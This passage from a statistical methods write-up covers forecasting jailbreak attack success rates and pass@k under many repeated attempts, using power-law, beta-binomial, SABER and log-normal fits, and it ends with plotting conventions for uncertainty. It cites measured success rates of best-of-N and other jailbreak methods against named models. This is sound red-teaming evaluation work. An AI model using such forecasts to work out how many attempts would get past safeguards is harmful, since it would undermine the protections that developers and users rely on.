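Uncertainty about b therefore means uncertainty about the success rates of the hardest problems. When Hughes and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 35 of the 159 requests had not succeeded after 10,000 attempts each. A forecast for a million attempts depends almost entirely on how the success rates of those 35 are distributed, but 10,000 failures show only that each rate is probably below 0.0003.

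### What a finite benchmark must do in the end

These theorems describe a population with a continuous density. A benchmark has P particular problems, and its failure rate is a sum of P exponentials:

F(k) = (1/P) Σ (1 − p_i)^k.

No finite benchmark can follow a power law forever, because the hardest problem dominates this sum at large enough k. If its success rate is p_min and no other problem shares that rate, F(k) approaches (1 − p_min)^k/P, which is exponential. If z problems have a success rate of exactly 0, F(k) levels off at z/P. The running example ends in exponential decay, and its altered version, with ten impossible problems, levels off at a pass@k of 0.90.

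The left-tail formula shows roughly when the power law must end. The expected number of problems with a success rate below x is P·(C/b)·x^b, which equals one when x is about the success rate of the hardest problem. For that x, the power law at k = 1/x gives F(k) = Γ(b + 1)/P, and Γ(b + 1) is between 0.89 and 1 for any b up to 1. The curve therefore departs from the power law when about one problem remains unsolved. If the fitted law for Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to hold, reaching that point would take about 600 million attempts.

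This happens much sooner for an easily broken model. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law in the same test. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a heavy left tail, since every request was broken within the budget. But a population with a heavy left tail could produce the same curve if none of its hardest requests were among the 159 tested.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) makes this argument about a crossover from power-law to exponential behavior that Halder and colleagues had reported in jailbreak data. Biroli tested 400 requests from AdvBench with 10,000 random alterations each. The local exponent, the slope of −log F(k) against log k, jumped from about 2 to about 100 once the hardest request dominated. Random subsets of the requests followed a common curve at first and then diverged from it, with larger subsets diverging later. This is good evidence that the benchmark's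 size determined where the crossover occurred.

Errors by the judge may also have contributed. A false-positive rate that is the same for all requests keeps every request's flag rate above a fixed minimum, which makes the decay exponential even in an infinite population. Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of replies, but in a blind audit people found only 14% of those flagged replies harmful. A stricter judge flagged 0.3% of the same replies, and people agreed with 79% of those flags. For one model, the hardest request took about 100 attempts to break according to the first judge and more than 10,000 according to the second.

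### Fitting the distribution in bins

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution by sorting problems into bins by observed success rate. They chose a family of distributions, calculated the probability of each bin, and adjusted the parameters to make the observed bin counts as likely as possible. The lowest bin runs from 0 to 1/n, the smallest nonzero rate measurable with n attempts, and contains the problems with no successes.

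The left-tail formula shows that the group of problems with no successes in n attempts is nearly the same size as the group with success rates below 1/n, although the two groups can contain different problems. The ratio of their sizes is again Γ(b + 1), so for b up to 1, the lowest bin is at most about 11% too small.

Schaeffer and colleagues say this method's tenfold gain in accuracy over least squares is equivalent to using 100 to 10,000 times less computation. When applied to all the real data, the two methods gave similar exponents for mathematics problems but less similar ones for jailbreaks. They attribute the larger difference for jailbreaks to runs that stopped at the first success.

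Kazdan and colleagues criticize two steps of this method. The fitted distributions have an adjustable maximum because even the easiest problem on many benchmarks has a success rate of only 0.01 or 0.1. The method sets this maximum to the largest observed rate times (n + 1)/n, a formula for the uniform distribution that isn't justified for a scaled beta. But they found that estimating the maximum properly did not improve predictions, which makes sense because the maximum mainly affects the easiest problems.

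They also argue that the bins give the left tail too much weight. They drew 10,000 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 100 attempts at each problem, and the binned fit was visibly skewed towards zero. They blame bins that are wider at small values, but they also describe the bins as logarithmic, which would make the lowest ones narrow. Narrow bins could cause the same skew. In this simulation, about 1% of problems have no successes. If the lowest bin ended at 0.0001, it should contain 0.01% of the problems, but all those without a success would fall into it, making the left tail look a hundred times too heavy.

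### The beta-binomial likelihood

The beta-binomial model needs no bins. If a problem's success rate is p, the probability of c successes in n attempts is C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c). The rate is unknown, so the model averages this over a beta distribution with density p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1)/B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Multiplying the two simply adds the exponents:

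P(c) = C(n, c)·∫ p^(c+α−1)·(1 − p)^(n−c+β−1) dp / B(α, β) = C(n, c)·B(c + α, n − c + β)/B(α, β).

The log-likelihood for the whole benchmark, leaving out terms without α or β, is

Σ log B(c_i + α, n_i − c_i + β) − P·log B(α, β).

A computer finds the α and β that maximize this likelihood. A problem with no successes needs no special treatment, because the likelihood averages over every success rate it might have.

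Setting c = 0 and n = k gives the average failure rate,

F(k) = B(α, β + k)/B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·k^(−α).

The exact form is also the product of the fractions (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to k − 1. After j failures in a row, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). With α = 0.4 and β = 11.6, this probability is 3.3% on the first attempt, 0.36% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The main assumption of a beta-binomial forecast is that the chance of success keeps declining this way beyond the data.

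Kazdan and colleagues tested the method with budgets averaging 1 to 100 attempts per problem and predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. On their mathematics, programming and jailbreak data, the beta-binomial predictions were at least as accurate as those of the older methods for every model, k and budget they tried. For the reasons given earlier, these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the beta-binomial fit.

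Precision depends more on the number of problems than on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues simulated 159 requests with α = 0.4 and β = 4, and found that the estimates had almost as narrow a spread with 50 attempts per request as with 1,000. The curvature of the likelihood gives a standard error for α of about 0.054 with 50 attempts and 0.040 with 1,000, so twenty times as many attempts reduce the error by only a quarter. With unlimited attempts, the standard error would still be 0.036. This remaining error comes from having only 159 requests, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of requests.

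### From a fit to a forecast

Both SABER estimators follow from the large-k formula above. SABER-Plugin uses it directly, and SABER-Anchored uses only its exponent. Under the beta model, a request that is unbroken after n attempts is still unbroken after N with probability F(N)/F(n), or about (n/N)^α. SABER-Anchored multiplies the observed share of unbroken requests by this probability. If the beta distribution fits poorly at high success rates, the observed share corrects for most of the effect on ASR@n, but the projection from n to N still depends on the left tail.

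Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1,000 for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The anchored predictions had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, averaged over five runs, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The results for GPT-4.1-mini were:

| Attack method | Judge | ASR@1,000 | Baseline | SABER-Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
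| ADV-LLM | LLM classifier | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| Text augmentation | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text augmentation | LLM classifier | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | HarmBench classifier | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | LLM classifier | 98.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% |

The 86% reduction in error that Feng and colleagues highlight is relative to the plug-in estimate, which can never exceed the share of requests already broken, so almost any reasonable extrapolation would beat it. They also found the anchored version more accurate than a log-log regression.

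SABER-Anchored also usually underestimated the risk. Nine of its 12 predictions of attack success were too low, two were too high, and one was exact. In the worst case, it predicted that 17.5% of requests would remain unbroken, when the true figure was 11.4%.

### A forecast with its error

Suppose 60% of 159 requests break within 100 attempts, and the fitted α is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.05. The anchored forecast for 1,000 attempts is

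1 − 0.40·(100/1,000)^0.40 = 0.84.

Feng and colleagues calculate a 95% interval by putting both ends of the interval for α, here 0.302 and 0.498, into the same formula, which gives 0.80 to 0.87. The standard error of 0.05 for α is slightly too low in this example, since the likelihood implies about 0.06.

This interval treats the ASR at 100 attempts as exact. For a population of similar requests, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/159) = 0.039. The forecast multiplies the unbroken share by another factor, so it is easiest to combine the errors on a logarithmic scale:

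Var(log F(N)) = Var(log F(n)) + L²·Var(α) − 2L·Cov(log F(n), α), with L = ln(N/n).

The standard error of log F(100) is 0.039/0.40 = 0.097, and the error in α contributes 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.115. If the two errors were independent, the interval would be 0.79 to 0.88.

They are not independent, however, because both estimates come from the same requests. A sample with unusually many hard requests has a higher unbroken share and a lower fitted α, and both make the forecast ASR lower. For a beta-binomial fit to data like these, the correlation between log F(100) and α is roughly −0.8. Including it widens the interval to 0.76 to 0.89, nearly twice the width of the original one:

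| N | Forecast ASR | Error in α only | Both errors, correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.841 | 0.800 to 0.873 | 0.764 to 0.893 |
| 10,000 | 0.937 | 0.900 to 0.960 | 0.883 to 0.966 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990 | 0.975 to 0.996 | 0.971 to 0.997 |

The intervals get narrower as N grows, but only because the ASR can't exceed 1. At a million attempts, the share of unbroken requests could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%, a factor of more than eight, compared with a factor of about two at 1,000 attempts.

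The uncertainty is more obvious when the evaluator asks how many attempts it takes to reach a given ASR. Rearranging the anchored formula for a target τ gives

N = n·[(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

In the example, reaching 95% takes about 18,000 attempts, with an interval from 6,500 to 98,000 due to the error in α alone. Feng and colleagues tested this calculation on three cases and predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, compared with true values of 484, 320 and 223. Those predictions started from 200 attempts per request, so they extrapolated very little. Feng and colleagues also write that the ASR rises quickly when α is small, but their formula implies that it rises slowly.

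A bootstrap over whole requests, as for the regression, automatically accounts for the correlation between ASR@n and α. It still assumes that the beta distribution describes the left tail.

### When the beta assumption is wrong

The running example does not follow a beta distribution, since half its problems have a success rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.01. With 50 attempts per problem, the best beta-binomial fit is approximately Beta(0.32, 1.15). The table compares its predictions with the true values for the original benchmark and for the version with ten impossible problems:

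| k | Beta fit | Original benchmark | Altered benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Up to k = 50, the fit is off by about three points. At k = 1,000, it is 11 points too low for the original benchmark and nearly right for the altered one by coincidence. Anchoring the fit at k = 50 doesn't help, because it changes the forecast for k = 1,000 from 0.89 to 0.88. More problems of the same two kinds would narrow the interval around these wrong forecasts.

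Comparing the observed counts with the beta fit would expose part of the problem. The fit predicts that about 21 of the 100 problems will have 5 to 14 successes in 50 attempts, but the benchmark almost never produces any. An evaluator who saw this could switch to a mixture of two beta distributions. The same check would not distinguish the original benchmark from the altered one, because they differ only in problems that the model rarely or never solves. A good fit to the observed counts is therefore necessary for a reliable forecast but not sufficient.

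Impossible problems require an extra parameter, since a beta distribution assigns no probability to a success rate of exactly 0. A zero-inflated model assumes that a share π of the problems is impossible and that the rest follow a beta distribution. The probability of no successes in n attempts becomes π + (1 − π)·F(n), and the forecast becomes

pass@k = (1 − π)·(1 − F(k)).

Pass@k now has a ceiling of 1 − π. But either a larger π or a heavier left tail can explain the same problems with no successes. The running example has about 30 such problems, and if π could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1. It makes sense to fit the model with and without π and report both forecasts if they differ. Problems known to be impossible, such as those with a wrong answer key, should be removed or counted separately rather than estimated as part of π.

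The left tail can also be lighter than a beta distribution's. Biroli models the logarithm of the success rate as approximately normal across requests. The density then falls faster than any power of p as p approaches 0, so the exponent rises slowly with k and never levels off. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli fitted a median success rate of about 1.2% and a standard deviation of 1.76 for the logarithm of the success rate. With these values, the local exponent is about 0.5 at k = 100 and 1.5 at k = 10,000. Keeping the exponent fixed at its k = 100 value would leave 3.7% of requests unbroken after 10,000 attempts, compared with 0.4% under the log-normal model.

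Biroli fitted the log-normal model, a beta distribution and a power law to results from up to 100 alterations per request, then compared their predictions for up to 10,000. The log-normal model's predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for both Qwen models tested. The beta distribution's were typically off by a factor of 1.7 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The log-normal model also did better with the stricter judge and when Biroli fitted it to half of the requests and predicted the other half.

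A rising exponent would explain why most of the SABER forecasts were too low, since a fixed exponent underestimates how quickly the remaining requests break. But the evidence that the log-normal model is better comes from two small models and one set of requests. Replacing the beta distribution everywhere would be premature, particularly for mathematics and programming, which Biroli did not test. Fitting both distributions shows roughly how much the forecast depends on the assumed left tail.

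### How noisy is the "ground truth"?

These tests compare forecasts with measured values, which also have errors. Feng and colleagues measured ASR@1,000 using 10,000 attempts per request. Because this is ten times k, the standard error can't exceed 14 percentage points for a single request, or 1.1 points for the average over 159 requests. For a typical beta distribution and an ASR of 88%, the standard error of the average would be about 0.3 points. The measured values are therefore accurate enough to show that SABER beats the baseline, but not to rank two methods whose errors differ by a few tenths of a point.

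That standard error applies only to those 159 requests. The error from choosing the requests mostly cancels, as in the forecast test by Hughes and colleagues. For a new set of 159 requests with an expected ASR of 88%, the ASR would have a standard error of up to 2.6 points, which is more than SABER's mean error of 1.66. A test by Feng and colleagues gives some indication of this effect. When they fitted the model to 40 requests and predicted the ASR for all 159, the mean error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

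Kazdan and colleagues also use 10,000 attempts per problem as their ground truth. On a benchmark of 128 problems, the standard error of that ground truth is at most 1.2 percentage points at k = 1,000 but could reach 4.4 points at k = 10,000, where each problem's estimate is either 0 or 1. In the worst case, a mean squared error of 0.00015 at k = 1,000 could come entirely from noise in the ground truth. Any jailbreak runs that stopped at their first success would also add bias.

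Biroli's comparison has a different weakness because it measures error on a logarithmic scale. For the smaller Qwen model, the beta and log-normal predictions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only where the unbroken share was below 0.1%, which is less than half a request out of 400. Measurements in that range depend on the one or two hardest requests, so they can't show which distribution better describes the population. The result for the larger model is more convincing because its predictions diverged earlier, within a few hundred attempts, when many more requests were still unbroken.

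Schaeffer and colleagues' synthetic test has no such noise because they chose the true exponent themselves. But they also chose the left tail of the success rates, so the test can't show what kind of left tail real benchmarks have. They report that their method also did well when the fitted distribution family didn't match the simulated one.

The tests on real data use at most 10,000 attempts per problem. They support forecasts about ten times beyond the data, and Biroli's tests extend to a hundred times. A forecast for a million attempts goes a hundred times beyond the largest k measured in these studies.

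## How should uncertainty be drawn on a power-law plot?

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so an error bar that is symmetric on a linear axis becomes asymmetric on a logarithmic one. For an interval of 0.02 ± 0.01, the lower half is longer because 0.01 is smaller than 0.02 by a factor of 2, while 0.03 is larger by a factor of only 1.5. If the lower end is zero or negative, it has no position on the axis. Plotting software may then omit the lower half or extend it to the edge of the figure, so that its length depends on the axis limits and not on the data.

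An interval that stays between 0 and 1 avoids most of these problems. After 1 success in 50 attempts, the Wald interval starts at −0.019, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.0005 to 0.106. On a logarithmic axis, the Clopper–Pearson error bar extends below the estimate by a factor of about 40 and above it by a factor of about 5. This asymmetry is correct because a single success in 50 attempts rules out high rates much better than low ones.

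### Transforming the ends

When the vertical axis shows −log(pass@k), the ends of the interval also swap, because −log(pass@k) falls as pass@k rises. The safest method is to compute the interval on the probability scale, transform both ends, and then sort them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 124 of 159 requests broke within 10,000 attempts. The 95% Wilson interval gives:

| | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
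|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0.709 | 0.780 | 0.837 |
| −log(ASR) | 0.178 | 0.249 | 0.343 |

The 0.178 comes from the upper end of the ASR interval. Plotting functions often take the distances from the point to the ends of the interval instead of the ends themselves. Here those distances are 0.071 below the point and 0.095 above it. Transforming the half-width of the ASR interval would give a meaningless number.

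This axis cannot show a pass@k of 1, because −log(1) = 0. If attacks succeeded on 157 of 159 requests, the Wald interval for the ASR would be 0.970 to 1.005, but −log(1.005) is negative and cannot be drawn. The Wilson interval, 0.955 to 0.997, becomes 0.0035 to 0.046, which fits on the axis. If attacks succeeded on all 159, the point itself could not be drawn, but the evaluator could still be 95% confident that the ASR is above 0.981. A downward arrow starting at −log(0.981) = 0.019 would show this bound.

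### Problems with no observed success

A problem with no successes has an observed rate of zero, which cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Astronomers and physicists commonly draw such a result as an upper limit with an arrow pointing down from it, and give the confidence level in the caption. The same convention works here. After 50 failures, the arrow would start at 0.058, the exact 95% upper limit. It could also start at 1/n, the resolution limit for n attempts, but the confidence level would then be only about 63%, because a problem with a success rate of exactly 1/n fails n times in a row about 37% of the time.

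In a histogram, problems with no successes in n samples naturally go in a separate, marked bin below 1/n, like the lowest bin in the fit by Schaeffer and colleagues. The bin should have no left edge on the axis, because the true success rates of these problems could be arbitrarily small.

Other treatments change the apparent left tail. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and the share with a success rate below x is x^0.3. The evaluator makes 1,000 attempts at each. On average, about 50 problems have observed rates of 0.1 or more, 25 are between 0.01 and 0.1, 14 are between 0.001 and 0.01, and 11 have no successes. The true pass@10,000 is 0.94. The last column below is the plug-in estimate from the rates as drawn:

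| Treatment of the 11 problems | Apparent left tail | Implied pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | Ends at 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Add 10⁻⁶ to every rate | Separate cluster of nearly impossible problems | 0.89 |
| Add 0.0005 to every rate | One more well-filled decade, then nothing | 1.00 |
| Put them in a marked bin below 0.001 | Continues to an unknown depth | 0.89 to 1.00 |

Only the marked bin leaves open a range of values, and the true value lies within that range. Adding a constant is arguably worse than dropping the problems, because it creates a visible feature at a position the evaluator chose.

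Histogram bins near the smallest measurable rate should span at least a factor of two. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the smallest nonzero rates are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, so a histogram with ten bins per decade has empty bins between them. These gaps come from the measurement, but readers could easily mistake them for boundaries between separate groups of problems.

The vertical axis also needs a clear label, because a reader who confuses counts per decade with counts divided by bin width will get the exponent wrong by 1. In this benchmark, the number of problems per decade halves with each decade to the left, which is a slope of 0.3 on log-log axes. If the evaluator divides each count by the width of its bin, the slope becomes −0.7, and the same tail appears to rise toward the left. Both plots are correct, since the first shows p^b and the second shows p^(b−1).

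Problems with different numbers of attempts have different resolution limits, so a problem with 0 successes in 10 attempts should not share a bin with one that has 0 in 1,000. Drawing a separate arrow for each problem, colored by its number of attempts, shows the difference.

Zeros can also remove whole curves from a plot. Hughes and colleagues compare best-of-N attacks with a baseline that repeats the unaltered request 500 times, and they leave out any curve whose ASR is 0%. They disclose this in the captions, but 0 of 159 requests is still a measurement, with a 95% upper limit of 1.9%. An arrow at 1.9% would have let readers compare that baseline with the others.

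### Bars, bands and bootstrap curves

The points at different k share their data and lie close to a smooth curve even when that curve is wrong, but separate error bars make them look like separate measurements. A reader may mistake nine points near a line that passes well inside every bar for nine confirmations of the power law, or for evidence that the bars are too long.

Connecting the ends of the bars gives a pointwise band. A 95% pointwise band has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any single k, but a lower chance of containing the whole curve. For the nine points of the simulated jailbreak test used earlier, the second chance is roughly 80% under a normal approximation.

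A band that contains the whole curve 95% of the time has to be wider. The evaluator can build one from the same bootstrap over problems as before:

1. Compute the curve y = log(−log(pass@k)) for each resample, and the standard deviation of y at each k.
2. For each resample, find the largest distance from the original curve at any k, in units of that standard deviation.
3. Take the 95% quantile of these largest distances, m, and draw the band at y ± m standard deviations.

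For the nine points in the simulated test, m is about 2.6 instead of 1.96, so the band is about a third wider than the pointwise one.

For jailbreak runs with a common cap, there is a simpler method that needs no bootstrap. The share of requests broken by attempt k is the empirical distribution function of the first success time. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then gives a 95% band for every k at once:

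ASR@k ± √(ln(2/0.05)/(2P)).

With 159 requests, this band is ±10.8 percentage points, while a pointwise interval is at most ±7.8. The band is wider than necessary where the ASR is near 0 or 1, but it is easy to check by hand.

A third option is to draw the bootstrap curves as thin lines. Unlike either band, this shows whether the curves mostly shift up and down together or tilt and bend. But the outer edge has no fixed meaning, because it moves outwards as more curves are added. With 100 bootstrap curves, the highest and lowest at any one k typically lie about 2.5 standard errors from the center. When the shape of the curve is in question, a whole-curve band with about 20 faint bootstrap curves inside it seems the best compromise. The pointwise interval is the right choice for reading off the ASR at one chosen k.

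### The curve, the line and the next measurement

A plot with a fitted power law can show uncertainty about three quantities, and the same gray shading could stand for any of them. The table gives 95% pointwise intervals for the simulated test, using the nine-point ordinary fit with the full covariance:

| Quantity | k = 64 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR, from the measurement at that k | 30% to 49% | not measured |
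| True ASR, from the fitted line | 32% to 48% | 75% to 89% |
| Result of a new test on 100 fresh requests | 28% to 52% | 70% to 91% |

The fitted line is only slightly more precise than a single point because the nine errors are correlated. Fitting the line reduces the standard error in the middle of the range by about 15%, whereas it would reduce it by almost two-thirds if the errors were independent.

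The interval for a new test is wider because the new requests add their own sampling error. To calculate it, the evaluator adds the variance of that error to the variance of the line on the log-log scale, then transforms back. It is the right interval for checking whether a later evaluation agrees with a forecast. If the later evaluation uses the same requests, most of the between-request error cancels and the interval should be narrower. The rows based on the line also assume that the power law is true.

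### How readers misread error bars

An error bar can show one standard error, which contains the true value about 68% of the time, or a 95% interval, which is almost twice as long. Without a caption, a reader can't tell which is drawn.

Error-bar overlap is an unreliable test of whether two results differ. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 2.77 standard errors. The 95% intervals stop overlapping only at 3.92, so two significantly different results can have intervals that overlap by almost 30% of their length. Bars of one standard error can be separate even when the difference is not significant, since two bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16. These thresholds don't apply when both curves use the same problems, and it is then better to plot the paired difference in its own panel.

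Readers may also take a 95% interval as a prediction of the next result. If someone repeats the evaluation with new problems and the same sample size, the new estimate falls inside the old interval only about 83% of the time, because both estimates contain error.

### Some published figures

The error bars in Hughes and colleagues' plot leave out the variation between requests and should shrink to zero at the largest N. This makes the right-hand end of the curve, which matters most for a forecast, look like the best measured part.

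Hughes and colleagues overlay the fitted lines on shaded error bars and note that models such as GPT-4o curve slightly downward, which they say may suggest better than power-law scaling. Their published percentages give GPT-4o a slope of 0.32 between 50 and 500 attempts and a steeper 0.39 between 1,000 and 10,000. If the 159 requests are treated as a sample from a population of similar requests, the second slope alone has a standard error of about 0.08, so the choice of requests could easily explain the difference. The downward curve may be real, but the shading makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

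Kazdan and colleagues shade the range of k that the sampling budget can measure directly and leave the extrapolated range white. More papers should do this, because it separates measurement from assumption at a glance. In their figure, the shading also makes it clear that the older methods go wrong mainly in the white region. But with 10,000 attempts divided equally among 128 problems, the boundary falls at k = 78, and the estimates just below it are among the noisiest. Under their adaptive allocation, easy problems may get only a few attempts each, so no single boundary applies to every problem.

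Two other choices in that figure are less helpful. Kazdan and colleagues describe the error bars in the caption as a bootstrap 95% percentile range but do not specify what they resampled. They also clipped the regression curves to 1, which makes the curves look like confident forecasts of complete success. If every resample is above 1, clipping leaves the error bar with no length. Letting the curve run off the top of the panel would show the regression's failure more plainly.

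Schaeffer and colleagues plot −log(pass_i@k) for every problem, with the benchmark average in black. This illustrates their argument well because readers can compare the steep individual curves with the gentler average. But a problem with no successes has an estimate of 0 at every k, and −log(0) is infinite, so the problem counts towards the average but has no curve. The curves for problems with very few successes have a misleading shape. After 1 success in n attempts, the unbiased estimate is k/n, so the plotted value −log(k/n) drops sharply towards zero as k approaches n, whatever the true success rate. Stopping each curve well before k = n would remove this effect, and stating how many problems are missing would explain the gap between the curves and the average.

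Jain and colleagues say in the caption that their shaded areas are standard errors and give the exact formula in an appendix, so readers can catch the mistake, noted earlier, in the verbal description.

### A recipe for one figure

The three panels of the figure below show the average curve, the success rates of individual problems, and the residuals of the fit. The bootstrap resamples whole problems, so the bands describe a population of similar problems.

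```
INPUT  c[i], n[i] for problems i = 1..P
n_min = smallest n[i]
K     = 5 to 10 values of k up to n_min, evenly spaced in log k,
        chosen in advance where pass@k should be 0.05 to 0.95
G     = a finer grid of k, continuing to the forecast

FOR each problem i and each k in K:
    q[i,k] = 1 - C(n[i]-c[i], k) / C(n[i], k)
    # runs that stop at the first success, with a common cap:
    # q[i,k] = 1 if the first success came by attempt k, else 0

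FUNCTION analyze(problems):
    Q[k]    = mean of q[i,k] over problems
    y[k]    = log(-log(Q[k]))
    line    = least-squares fit of y[k] on log(k)
    r[k]    = y[k] - line[k]
    RETURN y, r on K, and line on G

y, r, line = analyze(all problems)
REPEAT 2,000 times:
    draw P problems with replacement, keeping each whole row of q
    store y*, r*, line* = analyze(drawn problems)
    # if any Q[k] is 0 or 1, skip this draw and count it

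FUNCTION band(x, x*):
    s[k] = standard deviation of x*[k]
    m    = 95% quantile of the largest |x*[k] - x[k]| / s[k] over k
    RETURN x - m*s, x + m*s

The first panel plots -log(pass@k) against k, with both axes logarithmic. Points show the estimates, and shading shows the uncertainty band computed from the estimates and their bootstrap replicates. The fitted line is solid over the range of k used in the fit and dashed beyond it. Thin lines show the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, at each k, of the lines fitted to the bootstrap replicates. A vertical rule labeled "k = n" marks the smallest number of samples drawn for any problem.

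PANEL 2  problems sorted by c/n; success rate on a log axis
    IF c[i] > 0:  point at c/n with Clopper-Pearson bar
    IF c[i] = 0:  down arrow from 1 - 0.05^(1/n[i])
    tick at 1/n[i] for every problem; color shows n[i]
    print the number of problems with c[i] = 0

PANEL 3  log k against the residual r
    points r; shading between the ends of band(r, r*)
    horizontal rule at 0
```

The residuals in the third panel have their own band because the error bars from the first panel would be far too wide. An unusually hard set of problems moves the whole curve and the fitted line together, and this movement cancels in the residuals. If the residual band excludes zero at any k, that is evidence of curvature. A residual of 0.1 means that −log(pass@k) is about 10% above the line.

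Sorting the problems in the second panel avoids having to choose bins, but for a benchmark with thousands of problems, a histogram with a marked bin below 1/n is easier to read.

The caption should state:

- the model, its sampling settings, and the scorer or judge
- the number of problems, the range of attempts per problem, and whether runs stopped at the first success
- whether the bands refer to these exact problems or to a population
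- what each bar or band means (one standard error, a 95% interval at each k, or a 95% band for the whole curve), and what the bootstrap resampled
- how many problems had no successes, and the confidence level of their arrows
- the formula of the fitted curve, the range of k used to fit it, and where extrapolation begins
- any values, curves or resamples that the authors clipped or left out.
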